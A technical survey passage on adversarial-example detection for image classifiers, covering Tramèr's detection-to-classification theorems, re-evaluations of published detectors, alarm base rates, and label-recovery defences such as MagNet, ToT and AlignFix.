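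Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is always an invalid message such as 001 or 011, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. In Tramèr's construction, the inputs that $g$ accepts correspond to the valid messages.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

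The second theorem converts a classifier $f$ that is robust at ε/2 into a system $g$ that is robust with detection at ε. The system runs $f$ on $\hat x$ and rejects $\hat x$ if $f$ gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of it.

Suppose $f$ gives the correct label $y$ to everything within ε/2 of a clean input $x$. Then $g$ accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat x$, up to ε away, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so $f$ labels it $y$. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, then $f$ gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of $\hat x$, including the halfway point, so the label of $\hat x$ is also $y$.

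This system rejects every clean input whose label could change within ε/2, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, made the second construction practical by using PGD to search for a nearby change of label. The table gives robust accuracy, with each plain classifier trained for the budget it faces. The last column adds rejection to a network trained for 4/255 and attacks it at 8/255:

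| Dataset and network | Classifier, 8/255 | Classifier, 4/255 | With rejection, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The last two columns must agree if the system rejects exactly those images whose label can change within 4/255. The system on a clean image and the classifier at 4/255 then succeed under the same condition, which is that no change that small alters the correct label. The close match therefore mainly suggests that PGD was a good enough search in these tests. The first column shows the practical benefit of the factor of two. Rejection added about 9 to 17 percentage points to the robust accuracy of a classifier trained for the full budget.

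### A slow classifier that needs no new data

Nobody could run the classifier from the first theorem on real photographs. If pixel values change in whole brightness steps, up to $9^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{2931}$, lie within 4/255 of a small colour image. A gradient-based search would check only a tiny fraction of these and might miss the accepted image that the proof relies on.

But the classifier uses the finished detector as it is, so it needs no training data beyond the detector's. This makes the theorem a useful check on published results. Most researchers already assume that robust classifiers are possible, since small changes don't fool people. An explicit method for building one that beats the best existing classifiers on the same data would still be a breakthrough, even if the classifier were too slow to use.

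The check is only convincing if unlimited computing time would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is true, but argues that the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Researchers have also proved that, for one simple artificial task, robust classification needs extra data however much computation is available.

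Later evidence is more mixed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that more computation during training helps, as do better synthetic training images. But Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation on each new input, after training, and there is less reason to expect that to help.

The theorem also implies that some known limits on classification apply to detection. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget. The same limit then applies to detectors for that task at twice the budget. (Tramèr writes "half the budget", but the theorem supports only twice.) Limits that arise because a robust classifier would take too long to find do not carry over, since the theorem guarantees only a slow classifier.

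### What 14 detectors implied

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Few of the papers gave robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from figures that papers report more often:

$$1 - R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \ \ge\ 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - \text{clean error}.$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. Every failure involves a rejected clean input, a missed attack or a misclassified clean input, so the three rates add up to at least the total failure rate. The sum may count some inputs twice, in which case the true robust accuracy is higher.

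For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 that missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. It flagged up to 20% of clean images, and the network misclassified 5%. That leaves a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%, so the theorem implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. A likely explanation for the gap is that the detector-aware attack Raghuram and colleagues used was too weak.

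The test on handwritten digits used an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, and a detector can't reject the new image without also rejecting clean images.

A detector by Miller and colleagues, from 2019, implied an even larger leap. Its published results amounted to 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9, and therefore to a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier then reached 30%. The table sets these two beside three detectors from earlier sections:

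| Detector | Images and norm | ε | With detection, at ε | Best classifier, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Grosse and colleagues | Digits, L-infinity | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

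Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than the best one Tramèr had for comparison, and none of their papers mentioned this. Some of the leads were small, such as an ImageNet detector that implied 7% where the best classifier had 5%. The comparison may be a little unfair to the detectors at large budgets, because researchers mostly train robust classifiers for smaller ones, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for Miller and colleagues.

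Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as if they held for every attack within the budget. A 95% detection rate on FGSM images implies nothing about robust classification. The check shows only that results this good are unlikely to hold against an attacker who knows about the detector. Later attacks confirmed this for many of the 14 detectors, and a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' detector did no better in the 2026 verifier study.

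A detector can also pass the check and still fail. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two detectors that passed, probably because its published results included an attacker who knew about the noise, but later attacks broke it.

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their robust accuracy is mathematically proven. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier from 2020 had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. These results are very close to what the theorems predict, and the detector is fast enough to use. Tramèr cautions that the check means less for certified defences, since unlimited computation would clearly help to certify a classifier by making it possible to test every image within the budget.

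### The 2026 verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report robust accuracy with detection for their verifier, but Tramèr's bound gives an estimate from their CIFAR-10 averages. The protected network misclassified 7.0% of clean images, the verifier flagged 5.6% of them, and 57.2% of detector-aware PGD attacks at 8/255 got through:

$$1 - 0.070 - 0.056 - 0.572 \approx 0.30.$$

The theorem implies that this result would yield a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 30% at 4/255. Classifiers had already reached about 79% at that budget by 2021, so the verifier's result is plausible but modest.

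Even 30% may be too high, because each attack aimed at one chosen wrong class, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label could succeed more often. For the CW attack, which nearly always got past the verifier on CIFAR-10, the three rates add up to more than 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

Classifiers have also improved since 2021. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the full budget of 8/255 was 71.1% when Palumbo and colleagues made their comparison. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reached 73.7%, and Bunzel lists a model with 75.3% in the July 2026 comparison. That model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the network the verifier protects, but it is much larger.

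If a classifier never rejects an input, its robust accuracy with detection is at least as high as its ordinary robust accuracy. We can therefore compare the 75.3% directly with the verifier's 30%, and it is far better.

An operator who can't replace the protected network could use such a classifier as the verifier and reject every input on which the two disagree. If the large classifier labels an image correctly under every allowed change, any attack that fools the protected network causes a disagreement, and the system rejects the input. The system can therefore fail only on the 24.7% of images where the large classifier is not robust and the 7.0% that the protected network gets wrong even without an attack. By this calculation, which no experiment has tested, the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 68%, provided that the large classifier's 75.3% robust accuracy holds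 up against stronger attacks.

Robust classification at 8/255 may be approaching a limit. People also failed to recognise many of the attacked images that the 2024 study's best network got wrong, which suggests some of them no longer clearly show their original class. A detector could still reject these images, so rejection may become more valuable as classifiers improve.

### Results the theorems don't cover

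Many papers report only an AUC, and Tramèr says that a single AUC gives no useful bound. To see why, suppose a detector has an AUC of $A$ and the operator sets the false-positive rate to $p$. In the worst case, the detector misses a share $(1-A)/p$ of attacks. Choosing $p$ to make the total error as small as possible gives

$$1 - R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \ \ge\ 1 - 2\sqrt{1-A} - \text{clean error}.$$

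Before subtracting clean error, this guarantees 80% for an AUC of 0.99, 37% for an AUC of 0.90, and 9% for the verifier's AUC of 0.79. Subtracting the clean error from the verifier's 9% leaves almost nothing. An AUC is therefore useful for this check only when it is very close to 1.

Both theorems also require a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch changes one block of pixels by any amount, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of pixels in the block. This measure violates the triangle inequality. On a 32-by-32 image, an attacker could place a 25-pixel patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner. The two patches total 50 pixels, but the smallest square patch that covers both corners is the whole image, with 1,024 pixels. The theorems therefore don't show whether patches are easier to detect than to classify correctly.

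Tramèr states the second theorem for any metric, but its proof uses a point halfway between the clean input and the altered one. Such a point always exists for the L-infinity and L2 norms, but not always for text if distance is the number of changed words, because no sentence lies halfway between two that differ in a single word.

### What if computing time matters?

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study tasks in which a question can have many valid answers. They let the attacker send any input, so Tramèr's theorems don't apply directly. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task that no fixed model can handle safely, even with a detector, but that a defender can handle by computing more after seeing the question.

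In this task, each question is a snapshot of a long calculation that nobody can speed up by doing its steps in parallel. A valid answer to a snapshot from step ℓ is another snapshot from at least √ℓ steps later. That answer can also be the next question.

An attacker can make a fixed model fail by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it as new questions. If the developers could run a million steps of calculation during training, about 2,000 rounds take the attacker past that limit, and the model then gives an invalid answer. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted in a way that hides how far along the calculation they are. The attacker encrypts the question that makes the model fail in the same way, so a detector can't distinguish it from a harmless one. A defender who can compute after receiving the question needs only about a thousand more steps to answer it, and can do so without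 decrypting it.

In this task, answering correctly is easier than detecting the attack, contrary to the usual assumption. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a related proof that detection is strictly harder for some tasks of this kind. It also explains that classification is different because there are only a few possible labels, so a system that can check whether a label is right can find the right one by trying each in turn.

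This proof concerns an artificial task, and its practical importance for image classifiers is doubtful. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that do extra computation on each input. None of these defences did better than a fixed model against attacks that took the defence into account, and all were slower. They also cite experiments on language models that reason before answering, in which more computation improved robustness against many attacks, though not all.

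### Retraining on the attacked inputs

Tramèr's theorems apply to a system that stays fixed while the attacker works. In transduction, the defender instead waits for a batch of inputs and retrains the network on them, without knowing their labels or which ones are adversarial. Palumbo and colleagues combined transduction with rejection and got a better theoretical guarantee than either method gives alone.

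Their proof divides the attacker's change into thirds. Let $\tilde x$ be a clean input, $\tilde z$ its altered version up to ε away, and $z'$ the point one third of the way from $\tilde x$ to $\tilde z$. Suppose the retrained network correctly labels everything within ε/3 of $z'$, and the system rejects any input whose label can change within ε/3. The point two thirds of the way from $\tilde x$ to $\tilde z$ is within ε/3 of both $z'$ and $\tilde z$, so the network labels it correctly. If the system accepts $\tilde z$, then $\tilde z$ must have the same correct label.

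For this guarantee, it is enough that some classifier in the chosen family is perfectly robust at 2ε/3. The corresponding result for transduction without rejection needs one that is robust at 2ε. With $n$ training inputs and $n$ test inputs, the share of failures is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal H)\log(2n) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal H)$, measures how flexible the family of classifiers $\mathcal H$ is. The equivalent bound for rejection alone grows exponentially with a similar measure. However, the method may fail to find any suitable network unless the stricter condition at 2ε also holds. The VC dimension of a modern deep network is also far larger than the number of images in CIFAR-10, so the formula gives no guarantee for such networks.

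The practical version, TLDR, adversarially trains the network on the training images and the incoming images together, using the network's own predictions as labels for the incoming ones. It then rejects any image if PGD finds a nearby image that the network labels differently. To attack TLDR, Palumbo and colleagues repeatedly simulated the retraining and adjusted their images to fool the simulated networks. At 8/255, TLDR had a robust accuracy with rejection of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary classifiers in their comparison had 71.1% and 42.7%.

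In the first version of the paper, *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023), a smaller network reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10. Palumbo and colleagues took this as evidence that their evaluation was reliable, because it was below the 79% that classifiers had achieved at 4/255. The later figure of 81.6% is above 79%, so this check no longer supports the result. The evaluation may still be reliable, because the theorem doesn't cover retraining and the best classifiers at 4/255 have probably improved since 2021.

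It is also unclear how much the retraining contributes. When Palumbo and colleagues kept rejection but did not train on the incoming images, the smaller network's robust accuracy was still 72.5%. Without rejection, it was 51.6%, whether or not they trained on those images. In another test, where the attacker could attack the network directly, a fixed network with rejection scored 63.4%. Part of the gain from transduction may therefore come from the attacker having to guess what the final network will be.

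Training TLDR takes up to twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, and the defender has to repeat it for every new batch. To spread the training over more inputs, Palumbo and colleagues suggest batches about as large as the training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 images. The method might suit an archive that doesn't need labels immediately, but it would not suit a driving system, a face scanner, or any operator who has to leave the protected network unchanged.

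## What happens to the prediction once an input is flagged?

A flag means that the input looks altered. It doesn't show that the protected network's label is wrong, or give the correct label if it is. In Steinberg and Munro's experiment with 1,024 extra networks, the attacked network still classified 21% of the FGSM images correctly. A perfect detector of tampering would flag those images too, so a system that refused every flagged image would discard their correct labels.

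If a flagged input is a successful attack, its predicted label is wrong. When there are only two classes, the other label must be correct, so if a classifier that chooses between "healthy" and "pneumonia" wrongly labels a chest X-ray "healthy", the X-ray must show pneumonia. With ImageNet's thousand classes, 999 labels remain possible. Even with two classes, the operator doesn't know whether the attack succeeded, or whether there was one, and switching the label after a false alarm would usually make a correct prediction wrong.

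Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, divide defences accordingly. A "complete defense" lets the network do its original job on attacked inputs, so a classifier should still label them with acceptable accuracy. A "detection only" method raises an alarm so that the system can keep the input out of further processing. They also define a rectifier, which modifies an adversarial input to restore the prediction that the network made on the clean version. (If the network was wrong about the clean version, a perfect rectifier restores the mistake.)

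Most of the detectors in earlier sections only detect adversarial inputs. The operator has to decide what to do once an input is flagged, and can withhold the model's answer, ask a person, use another model's answer or try to recover the correct label.

### A gate can wait and a car can't

Withholding the prediction works well at a face-recognition gate, which checks whether a traveller matches a passport. If the network finds no match or the detector flags the input, the gate can stay shut while an officer checks the passport. An impostor gains nothing by triggering the detector, and an honest traveller who triggers it loses a few minutes. There is no need to work out what the network would have predicted without the attack.

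A moving vehicle has no single safe response to a flagged input, because the safe action depends on the correct label, which the detector doesn't provide. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, give the example of an attacked stop sign. If the car discards the image, it doesn't stop where it should. If it instead stops whenever the detector raises an alarm, a tampered speed-limit sign may make it halt in moving traffic.

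Asking a person to label the flagged input is the most reliable way to recover the correct label when the change is too small to see, because a reviewer can still recognize an altered stop sign without noticing the alteration. But a person takes seconds, and a car may have less time than that, so human review suits content moderation or medical scans better than driving.

### An attacker who only wants a refusal

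Akhtar and Mian distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, from attacks that accept any wrong label. Once a system can refuse to answer, an attacker can also try to make it refuse, which security researchers call denial of service. Someone who alters their own face at a face-recognition gate mostly denies service to themselves, but tampering with a road sign can deny it to other people who need the sign to be read.

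Causing a refusal is probably much easier than evading a detector, because the attacker doesn't have to fool the protected network and can make the change as crude as needed to trigger the detector. Gong and colleagues' detector, for example, flagged nearly all clean images after a further gradient-sign step. The detector-aware attacks in earlier sections all tried to lower the detector's score, so their results don't show how easily an attacker could raise it.

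The usual measure of success doesn't capture this problem. Robust accuracy with detection, which Tramèr uses, counts refusing a clean input as a failure but refusing an attacked one as a success in every case. Suppose two systems both classify the same 100 clean images correctly. Under attack, the first refuses all 100, while the second labels 90 correctly and 10 wrongly, whatever the attacker does within the budget. The first scores 100% and the second 90%. That ranking is sensible for the gate, but in the car the first system would read no road signs under attack. An operator who can't tolerate refusals should also check the share of attacked inputs that the system answers correctly, which is 0% for the first system and 90% for the second.

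Refusals can also overload the people who review them. An attacker could fill the queue with thousands of obviously altered images, then send the one they want to get through. If the operator responds by making the detector less sensitive, it will miss more altered images.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even without such flooding, reviewers may see very few real attacks. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are adversarial, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

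$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

On CIFAR-10 under detector-aware PGD, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier flagged about 43% of successful attacks and 5.55% of clean inputs. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 inputs were successful attacks, a detector would flag 43 of them along with about 5,540 clean inputs, so roughly one alarm in 130 would be real. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each alarm would need about fifteen and a half hours to check them all and would never see the other 57 attacks.

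Under heavy attack, a much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be real. If 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were adversarial, the detector would raise 4,300 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

An operator can also change the threshold. The table below again assumes 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs. Its first two rows use the verifier's measured rates, and the last two use rates invented for illustration. In those last two rows, the lower threshold flags 70% of attacks and 20% of clean inputs, and the second check then confirms 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones.

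| Rule | Attacks flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, 1% false positives | 22 | 999 | 2.2% |
| Verifier's own thresholds | 43 | 5,540 | 0.8% |
| Lower threshold | 70 | 19,980 | 0.3% |
| Lower threshold, then a second check | 63 | 400 | 13.6% |

Raising the threshold cuts the reviewers' work by more than four fifths but misses half of the attacks that the verifier would otherwise have caught. Lowering it catches more attacks but, without a second check, would flag too many inputs for a human team to review. An automatic second check, as in the cascades for language models, allows the first detector to be sensitive without sending 20,000 inputs to people.

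The result in the last row holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. Clean images that the first detector flags tend to be blurred or unusual, so the second may well flag them too. If the second check confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, about 4,000 clean inputs would remain instead of 400. An attacker who knows about both checks needs to evade only one, because the system raises a final alarm only when both flag the input.

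### Cleaning the image before classifying it

MagNet, an early attempt to combine detection with label recovery, appeared in *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017). Like the detector of Wójcik and colleagues, it uses autoencoders trained on clean data, but these rebuild the image itself instead of a hidden layer:

1. A detector measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the original and rejects the image if the difference is too large.
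2. On CIFAR-10, two further detectors compare the protected network's class probabilities for the original and the rebuilt image, and reject the image if they differ too much.
3. If all the detectors accept the image, a "reformer" passes the rebuilt version to the protected network, which supplies the final label.

Before the comparison in step 2, MagNet divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, and then applies softmax. Otherwise, softmax can turn very different logits into nearly identical probabilities. Suppose the network's two logits are 20 and 0 for the original image and 12 and 0 for the rebuilt one. Without the division, the first class gets a probability of almost exactly 1 both times. At a temperature of 10, its probabilities are 0.88 and 0.77.

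MagNet's detectors and reformer suit different attacks. An attack that makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label usually has to change the image more, so the detectors are more likely to flag it. A low-confidence attack changes the image less, so the reformer has a better chance of restoring the right label by rebuilding the image. Both work less well at intermediate confidence, but even there MagNet's accuracy on CW images from CIFAR-10 stayed above 80%.

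In MagNet's reported accuracy, an attacked image counts as a success if MagNet either labels it correctly or rejects it. MagNet scored between 76% and 100% by this measure across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, but the paper's overall figures don't show how many images received the right label. Kao and colleagues, as quoted by Morimoto and colleagues, found that a MagNet-style reformer alone recovered 45% to 73% of CIFAR-10 labels, depending on the attack. The attack settings may have differed, but an operator who needs labels should expect something closer to these figures than to MagNet's own.

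MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%. Eight reformers tested without detectors scored about 89%, so false alarms probably caused much of the loss.

None of these attacks adapted to the reformer. When the attacker knew the reformer, the CW attack reduced the network's accuracy to between 0% and 0.1%. MagNet therefore trains eight autoencoders and picks one at random. An image made against one of them seldom fooled the others, and accuracy returned to about 81%. Accuracy is near zero the one time in eight that the attacker guesses the right autoencoder and about 92% otherwise, which averages to roughly the same figure. If the system picks again for each input, an image sent ten times has a 74% chance of being matched at least once with the autoencoder it was made against.

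The attacker could also look for a change that fools all eight, but the paper didn't test this. It also didn't test an informed attack on the complete system, because its version of CW could handle only one network. The developers removed the detectors for this experiment, so it tested only the reformer.

### Attacking the image again

Morimoto and colleagues recover labels without trying to clean the image. Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, which leaves the image just across the boundary from its original class. A second attack, aimed at whatever label the network now gives, may push it back:

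1. Take a flagged image and the network's current label, say "dog".
2. Compute which pixel changes would make "dog" less likely.
3. Move the image in that direction until the label changes.
4. Return the new label.

The method needs the protected network's gradients, which a defender usually has, but it needs no training and very little tuning. Against seven untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, it recovered 91% to 100% of labels on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the CW attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.157, and a change of about 0.003 was enough to undo the attack. The method also recovered at least 97% of labels for spoken commands.

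Adding random noise is a less dependable way to return an input to its original class. Morimoto and colleagues adapted a method from text classification that makes 25 altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote on the label. For the five gradient-based attacks, it recovered 57% to 82% of CIFAR-10 labels with the best amount of noise they tried, but only about 15% with ten times as much, little better than guessing among ten classes. The recovery at the lower noise level fits Roth and colleagues' account, in which an attacked image lies in a narrow cone surrounded by its original class.

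The second attack works less well when the first one has pushed the image deep into another class. Morimoto and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on the classes that the network had ranked second to fifth for the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the share of labels recovered was:

| First attack | Aimed at second-ranked class | Aimed at fifth-ranked class |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.7% | 85.6% |
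| CW | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| FGSM | 95.7% | 12.2% |

Recovery was also low for FGSM aimed at the fifth-ranked class, at 17% on digits and 14% to 16% on ImageNet. FGSM had changed these images a lot, by an average L2 distance of 9.2 on CIFAR-10, which is eighteen times the RobustBench budget. Sometimes a third class lay between the wrong class and the right one, so the second attack stopped there. In other cases, the two classes were neighbours, but the gradient did not point towards the right one.

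Changes that large should be easy to detect, so the FGSM result might matter little by itself. But the easier results need as much caution. When any wrong label counted as success, BIM changed the images by only 0.27 on average, less than a sixth of what an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. An attacker who knew about the method could use the rest of the budget to move an image further from the boundary, or to a place where the nearest boundary is with a third class. Morimoto and colleagues did not test such an attack.

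The method also mislabels every correctly classified image that the detector flags by mistake, because it treats every image it receives as adversarial and keeps changing it until the label changes. Morimoto and colleagues combined the method with an existing detector, A²D, that flags images whose label is unusually easy to change. On CIFAR-10, one version of this detector caught 94% of attacked images, and the combined system labelled about 89% of attacked images correctly. But the detector also flagged 13.4% of clean images, and the system's accuracy on clean images was only 86.6%. A version that flagged images less readily kept clean accuracy at 96.4% but labelled about 74% of attacked images correctly.

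In the example of 100,000 inputs, attacking every flagged input again would recover at most 43 labels, but it would also change every correct label among the 5,540 false alarms. The method makes sense only with a detector that raises very few false alarms, or where attacks are common.

### Answering only when there is enough agreement

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. It judges them by two numbers. If $A$ is the event that the system answers, $\hat y$ is its label and $y$ is the correct one, then

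$$\text{coverage} = P(A), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\hat y \ne y \mid A).$$

A system that answers 90 of 100 inputs and gets 9 of those wrong has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 10%. Selective risk includes every mistake on an answered input, whatever its cause, so a false alarm on a clean image is useful if the network would have mislabeled it.

Whether false alarms fall on inputs the classifier gets wrong can matter more to overall accuracy than catching attacks. In the example, the classifier behind the 43% and 5.55% rates is wrong on 7% of clean inputs, or about 7,000 of them, compared with the 57 attacks that get through. If all 5,540 false alarms fell on those mistakes, the selective risk would be about 1.6%. If none did, it would be about 7.5%. The rates Vashagh and Razavi-Far report aren't enough to tell where between these limits their verifier falls. An operator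 still shouldn't treat all mistakes as equal, since an attacker may have chosen the 57 to do the most harm.

Lee and Vijayan (2025), in *Two out of Three (ToT)*, apply the idea to attacked images. Their method can accept the network's label, replace it or return a "null" answer. It collects three kinds of prediction:

- The original prediction is the network's label for the whole image.
- For the second, a separate segmentation model looks for the region that shows the kind of object the network has named, such as "dog". The network then labels that region by itself. ToT does this for both a blurred and an unblurred version.
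- The third comes from the network's last hidden layer. Lee and Vijayan sorted the features of training images into 1,000 clusters and counted how often each cluster occurred with each class. ToT uses these counts to find the two most likely classes for a new image.

If the original label matches a second prediction made from the blurred version, ToT accepts that label. Otherwise, it checks whether the most likely class from the hidden layer matches any of the other predictions, and returns that class if it does. If not, it tries the second most likely class in the same way. If that doesn't match either, it returns null.

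Suppose an attack makes the network label a photograph of a retriever "tabby cat". The network labels the blurred region "retriever", so "tabby cat" fails the first check. If the hidden layer also gives "retriever", two predictions agree and ToT returns the right label. If the hidden layer gives "sofa" first and "teapot" second, ToT returns nothing. If it gives "tabby cat" first, this matches the original prediction, and ToT returns the attacker's label even though that label failed the first check.

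Lee and Vijayan tested five networks on two subsets of ImageNet with 78 and 64 classes, using PGD and AutoAttack with perturbations limited to about 8/255. Without blurring, the second prediction often repeated the label produced by the attack. With a moderate blur, the first check flagged more than 80% of attacked images. When ToT gave a final answer on an attacked image, the answer was right 60% to 90% of the time, least often for VGG19 and most often for a vision transformer.

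For a car reading road signs, answers that are wrong at least 10% of the time may still be too risky. ToT can be made more cautious, but it then answers less often. Even without blurring, the first check withheld answers for about 6% of clean images, close to the verifier's rate, and that share rose with more blurring. Considering more candidates from the hidden layer led to fewer null answers but more wrong ones.

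The attacks did not account for ToT. All three predictions come from the same network, so they may share its weaknesses. An attacker who knew about ToT could search for a change that produces the same wrong label for the whole image and for a blurred region of it. ToT would then accept that label at the first check without using the third prediction, so the third prediction adds little security against such an attack.

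### Falling back on a sturdier model

An operator who needs an answer for every input can send the flagged ones to another model. An adversarially trained model is the natural choice because it is harder to fool. It is less accurate on clean images, so using it only for flagged inputs limits the loss of accuracy.

*AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) chooses between an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one by altering the image slightly and checking whether the two agree. The method is based on two observations. The models use different features, so an attack on one often leaves the other fairly accurate. They also tend to agree more when a change moves the image towards its correct class.

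AlignFix starts with the ordinary model's label and changes the image to make both models more likely to output that label. If the models then agree, it accepts the prediction. If they don't, it returns the robust model's original label. For example, the ordinary model may correctly label a clean image of a cat "cat" while the robust model labels it "dog". A small change towards "cat" should switch the robust model's label, so the system keeps the ordinary model's answer. If an attack has made the ordinary model label a cat "dog" while the robust model still labels it "cat", a change towards "dog" is less likely to switch the robust model's label, so the system is more likely to return "cat".

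The system always returns a label and raises no separate alarm, so an attacker can't make it refuse to answer. The label can still be wrong if the models agree on the wrong one or the robust model is mistaken.

Nirala and colleagues report that AlignFix works very well on CIFAR and ImageNet against black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't have the models' weights. These include attacks that transfer from another model, as well as decision-based and score-based attacks, which send the system many queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) explains that decision-based attacks use only the predicted labels, while score-based attacks also use the logits or probabilities and typically need fewer queries.

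AlignFix's success against black-box attacks doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who has both models' weights. That attacker could search for an image that both models give the same wrong label after the push. Han and colleagues' joint attack on a classifier and a vision transformer shows that an attacker can sometimes fool two very different models at once, though this should be harder when one of the models is adversarially trained.

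Query attacks can also adapt. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) studied defences that disrupt score-based attacks by altering the scores a model returns. They found that adaptive attackers could bypass even the best existing defence of this kind that needed no access to the model's parameters. AlignFix works differently, so this result isn't evidence that it fails, but it is a good reason to test AlignFix against query attacks designed around its agreement rule.
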